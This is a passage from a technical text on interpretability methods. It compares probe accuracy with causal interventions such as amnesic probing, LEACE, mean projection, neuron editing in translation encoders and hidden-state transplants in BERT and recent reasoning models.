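A probe could read phrase boundaries far better than the majority baseline, yet removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (a rank correlation of about 0.09). This figure doesn't mean much, because with only six properties a correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The amount removed also varied enormously, and ranking the properties by that amount gives exactly the same order as ranking them by damage. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance for this reason. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a high probe score does not guarantee that the model uses the property.

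Even that case applies only to the last layer and to visible words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. Removing the information from certain middle layers had a larger effect. BERT may have stopped using phrase boundaries before the last layer, even though the probe could still read them there.

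The kinds of errors a model makes can reveal more than its overall accuracy. When words were masked and information about 12 part-of-speech tags was removed, BERT's accuracy fell from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. Where it had predicted "and", "of" and "a", it now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect such errors from a model that lacked information about which part of speech belonged in the gap.

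### Setting single neurons in a translation system

Neither experiment involved translation, but Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) intervened on translation encoders in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. Their encoders were much like those of the early probing studies, with two LSTM layers of 500 units and attention. They trained the systems on United Nations documents and edited individual neurons, meaning single entries of the top layer's states.

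They first ranked the neurons in one system without using labels, by how closely each neuron's activity matched that of a neuron in another system. They reasoned that separately trained systems should develop similar neurons for whatever matters. In an English–Spanish system, setting the top 50 neurons to zero lowered the score by 15 to 20 BLEU points, while setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by only 2 or 3. Many top neurons tracked a word's position, and others tracked brackets, dates or tense. A tense neuron in an English–Arabic system had close counterparts in the systems for other languages but only weak ones in autoencoders, which fits the difference that Shi and colleagues had found with probes.

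To control a translation, Bau and colleagues found the neurons that best predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense. They then set those neurons to chosen values in the encoder's state for the source word before it reached the decoder. They chose each value relative to the neuron's average activations for, say, past and present, and it could lie well beyond either average. They counted an edit as successful if the translated word had the desired property.

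| Change in the Spanish translation | Neurons set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Changing one neuron shifted the verb in the Spanish translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" from "apoyó" (supported) through the imperfect "apoyaba" to "apoya" (supports). The best setting for changing tense lowered BLEU by about 2 points. The shift in tense is direct evidence that the decoder uses tense information from the encoder, which a probe's accuracy could only suggest.

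In 42 per cent of attempts to turn present into past, the source word aligned with no tensed word in the translation, so the edit often erased tense instead of switching it. Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender are spread over more neurons, although setting more than five did not help. Gender is also harder to change because a Spanish noun usually has a fixed one. To make "partes" masculine, the decoder had to produce a different word, "partidos". A low success rate therefore doesn't mean that the decoder doesn't use gender.

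### Why did the first two studies disagree about probes?

Belinkov points out that the agreement study and the amnesic probing study reached opposite conclusions. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can pick up features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded that a successful probe does not entail that the model uses the feature. As stated, both claims can be true, because a model may use some of the features that probes detect but not others, and one example is enough to support either claim.

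The experiments also tested different things. Giulianelli and colleagues strengthened or corrected information to test whether the model can respond to it, while Elazar and colleagues deleted information to test whether the model needs it. A model with two sources for the subject's number might respond to a change in one of them and still perform well without it.

The result also depends on which property is tested and where in the model. A language model can hardly predict "is" or "are" correctly without information about the subject's number, and the LSTM still had several words to process after the edit. BERT's last layer only had to output a word that was already visible, and phrase boundaries have no obvious use in that task. If Giulianelli and colleagues had picked a property that the next verb does not depend on, or Elazar and colleagues had tested only parts of speech, the two papers'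 results might well have agreed.

### Collateral damage

Removing a probe's direction can also destroy features that are merely correlated with the property. Let $h_1$ be 1 for past sentences and −1 for the rest, and let $h_2$ be 1 for sentences with "yesterday" and −1 for sentences with "now". Most states are then (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the probe that separates them with the widest margin weights both entries equally. Projecting out its direction sends both states to (0, 0). A decoder that used only $h_2$, the adverb, would lose its input, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it used tense. The projection also fails to remove tense from a past sentence with "now", because it leaves that sentence's state, (1, −1), unchanged.

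Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved in 2022 that a probe is likely to use features besides the property's own, even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Methods that rely on the probe may then fail to remove the property and, in the worst case, destroy everything the model needs for its task.

Elazar and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They attached the correct label to each edited state and retrained the prediction layer, reasoning that accuracy should recover if the missing label had caused the damage. Accuracy rose from 61.9 to 97.3 per cent with the 12-tag parts of speech, but reached only 73.8 per cent with grammatical relations, so removing those had clearly destroyed other information. Failure to recover is more reliable evidence than recovery, because retraining can compensate for other losses and adding the label without removing anything raised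 accuracy 3 to 4 points above the original model's.

A better reply is to remove less. Belrose and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average state is the same for every label, so only the differences between those averages have to be removed. In the two-dimensional example, the averages (2, 1) and (−1, 2) differ by (3, −1). Mean projection removes that direction instead of the probe's, which sends both averages to (0.5, 1.5) in a single step and leaves the perpendicular direction intact.

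The method of Belrose and colleagues, LEACE, also makes the averages equal, but moves the states as little as possible on the way. For a yes-or-no property it is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all states, $\delta$ is the difference between the two labels' averages, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states. The vector $w$ is the direction of a linear probe fitted by least squares. LEACE measures how far a state lies along $w$, but moves the state along $\delta$. The two vectors generally differ, because a probe also gives weight to entries that merely help it cancel out noise.

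Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. The table gives BERT's word accuracy in per cent after each removal and, after the slash, its accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was 94.1 per cent with nothing removed.

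| Property removed | Iterative projection / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

Iterative projection had to remove 779 directions for grammatical relations. For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones, so the test gave no evidence that the model uses those properties. The newer methods removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions, and with these methods all three properties passed the test. New probes then scored close to the majority baseline, so little linearly readable information was left.

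BERT does seem to use these properties, but the original effect sizes were much too large. Removing grammatical relations lowers performance by 7 to 15 points instead of 87, and the detailed parts of speech now matter more than the relations.

The random control could still be stricter, because removing the same number of directions can change a state by different amounts. In a state with 768 entries, a random direction carries on average 1/768 of the squared length, so removing 41 of them takes away only about 5 per cent. The directions between label averages may carry much more, which could explain part of the gap in the table. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also note that a few extreme states can distort an average, and they recommend running the controls every time.

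### Unnatural states and hidden copies

An edit can also produce a state that the model would never compute itself, and the model's response to it may not reflect how it normally works. When Bau and colleagues changed a number neuron's activation too much, the model translated "The interested parties" as "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is singular, as intended, but meaningless. Such an output can show that the neuron affects grammatical number, but not how the decoder translates ordinary sentences.

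To keep edited states close to those the model normally computes, researchers usually make small edits, preserve the length of the vector, or transplant states that the model computed for another input. None of these methods fully solves the problem. For example, a transplanted state is normal by itself, but its combination with the rest of the new sentence may not be.

Redundancy creates the opposite problem: an edit can have no effect even though the model uses the information. Suppose a decoder writes the past tense whenever $h_1 + h_2$ is above zero, and both entries are 1 for a past sentence. Setting either one to 0 leaves the sum at 1 and the translation unchanged, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that the decoder uses neither.

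Later layers can also restore information that an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12-tag parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points. In some cases, the parts of speech were easier to read from a later layer than before the removal. Linear erasure leaves non-linear traces that later layers can use, and attention can bring in the same information from other positions. No layer follows the last one to restore what was removed, so a null result there is easier to interpret, but removal at that point cannot show whether earlier layers used the information.

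For this reason it helps to test one place at a time. Lasri and colleagues (2022) did so for grammatical number in BERT, and found that the model relies on a linear encoding of number to make verbs agree. They found separate encodings for nouns and verbs, so erasing the direction found on nouns need not affect verbs. They also intervened at different layers to identify where number passes from the noun to its verb. After that point, erasing number at the noun should hardly affect agreement, even if a probe can still read it there. A researcher who tested only the noun in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use number.

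### Ablation and transplants in recent reasoning models

Interventions on newer models have also shown that a model may not rely on the directions a probe reads. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a model with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states, a slow "high-level" one and a fast "low-level" one. On Sudoku, linear probes on the high-level state predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether a cell's digit was repeated in its row. Projecting out the probe directions had a small effect, about the same as projecting out random directions, so Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probe directions have no special causal role. By contrast, setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19 percentage points.

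The experiment cannot quite show that the model ignores rule violations. Removing one direction tests only whether the model uses that direction, and the property can remain readable along others, as the two-dimensional example illustrates. There seem to be many such directions here. Probes trained for the same Sudoku property with different random seeds had directions with a cosine of only about 0.7. In the high-level state for mazes, the directions of several probes with 78 to 85 per cent accuracy were almost unrelated from one seed to the next.

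A richer set of features did not isolate the mechanism either. Rodrigues and Kang trained a sparse autoencoder on the Sudoku states. Deleting its 50 most active features lowered performance by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random features.

In their maze experiments, the effect depended heavily on the type of edit. Zeroing the low-level state at a single step reduced the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 points. Replacing it with the state from a different maze, from the fifth step onwards, reduced the share by 43 to 56 points. Apparently the model can rebuild a missing state, but a wrong one causes errors. With zeroing alone, the low-level state would have seemed to matter little. Probes did not reveal the difference either, since they read path validity about equally well from both states (96 and 92 per cent).

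*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reverses the usual order by using probes to predict the outcome of an intervention. The intervention replaced the last state of a prompt that asked for a direct answer with a state copied from written reasoning on the same question. The probes predicted whether the copied state would correct the model's answer. Across 25 tasks with 9,120 questions, an average of 17 per cent of the copied states led Llama 3.1 8B to the correct answer, compared with 28 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

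Because the label records what a state does to the output, a good score here is evidence about effects, unlike an ordinary probe's score. It does not show that the model responds to the probe's own direction. The probe's weights had a median cosine of only 0.30 (Llama) and 0.23 (Qwen) with the direction in which successful and unsuccessful states differed, much as $w$ and $\delta$ differ in LEACE.

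The researchers therefore steered with averages instead of probe weights. For each question, they took the average of its successful states and subtracted half the average of its unsuccessful ones. They then rotated the direct prompt's last state to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length. Accuracy rose from 46 to 85 per cent for Llama and from 52 to 86 per cent for Qwen, higher than with written reasoning (69 and 77 per cent). Rotating towards the unsuccessful average instead lowered accuracy to 9 and 16 per cent.

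These gains are weaker evidence of hidden ability than they look. Each direction came from sorting roughly 200 states by whether they led to the known correct answer, so it may just encode that answer. An average direction for a whole task, which could not encode the answer to any one question, left accuracy at 46 per cent for Llama and 50 per cent for Qwen, no better than the direct prompt.
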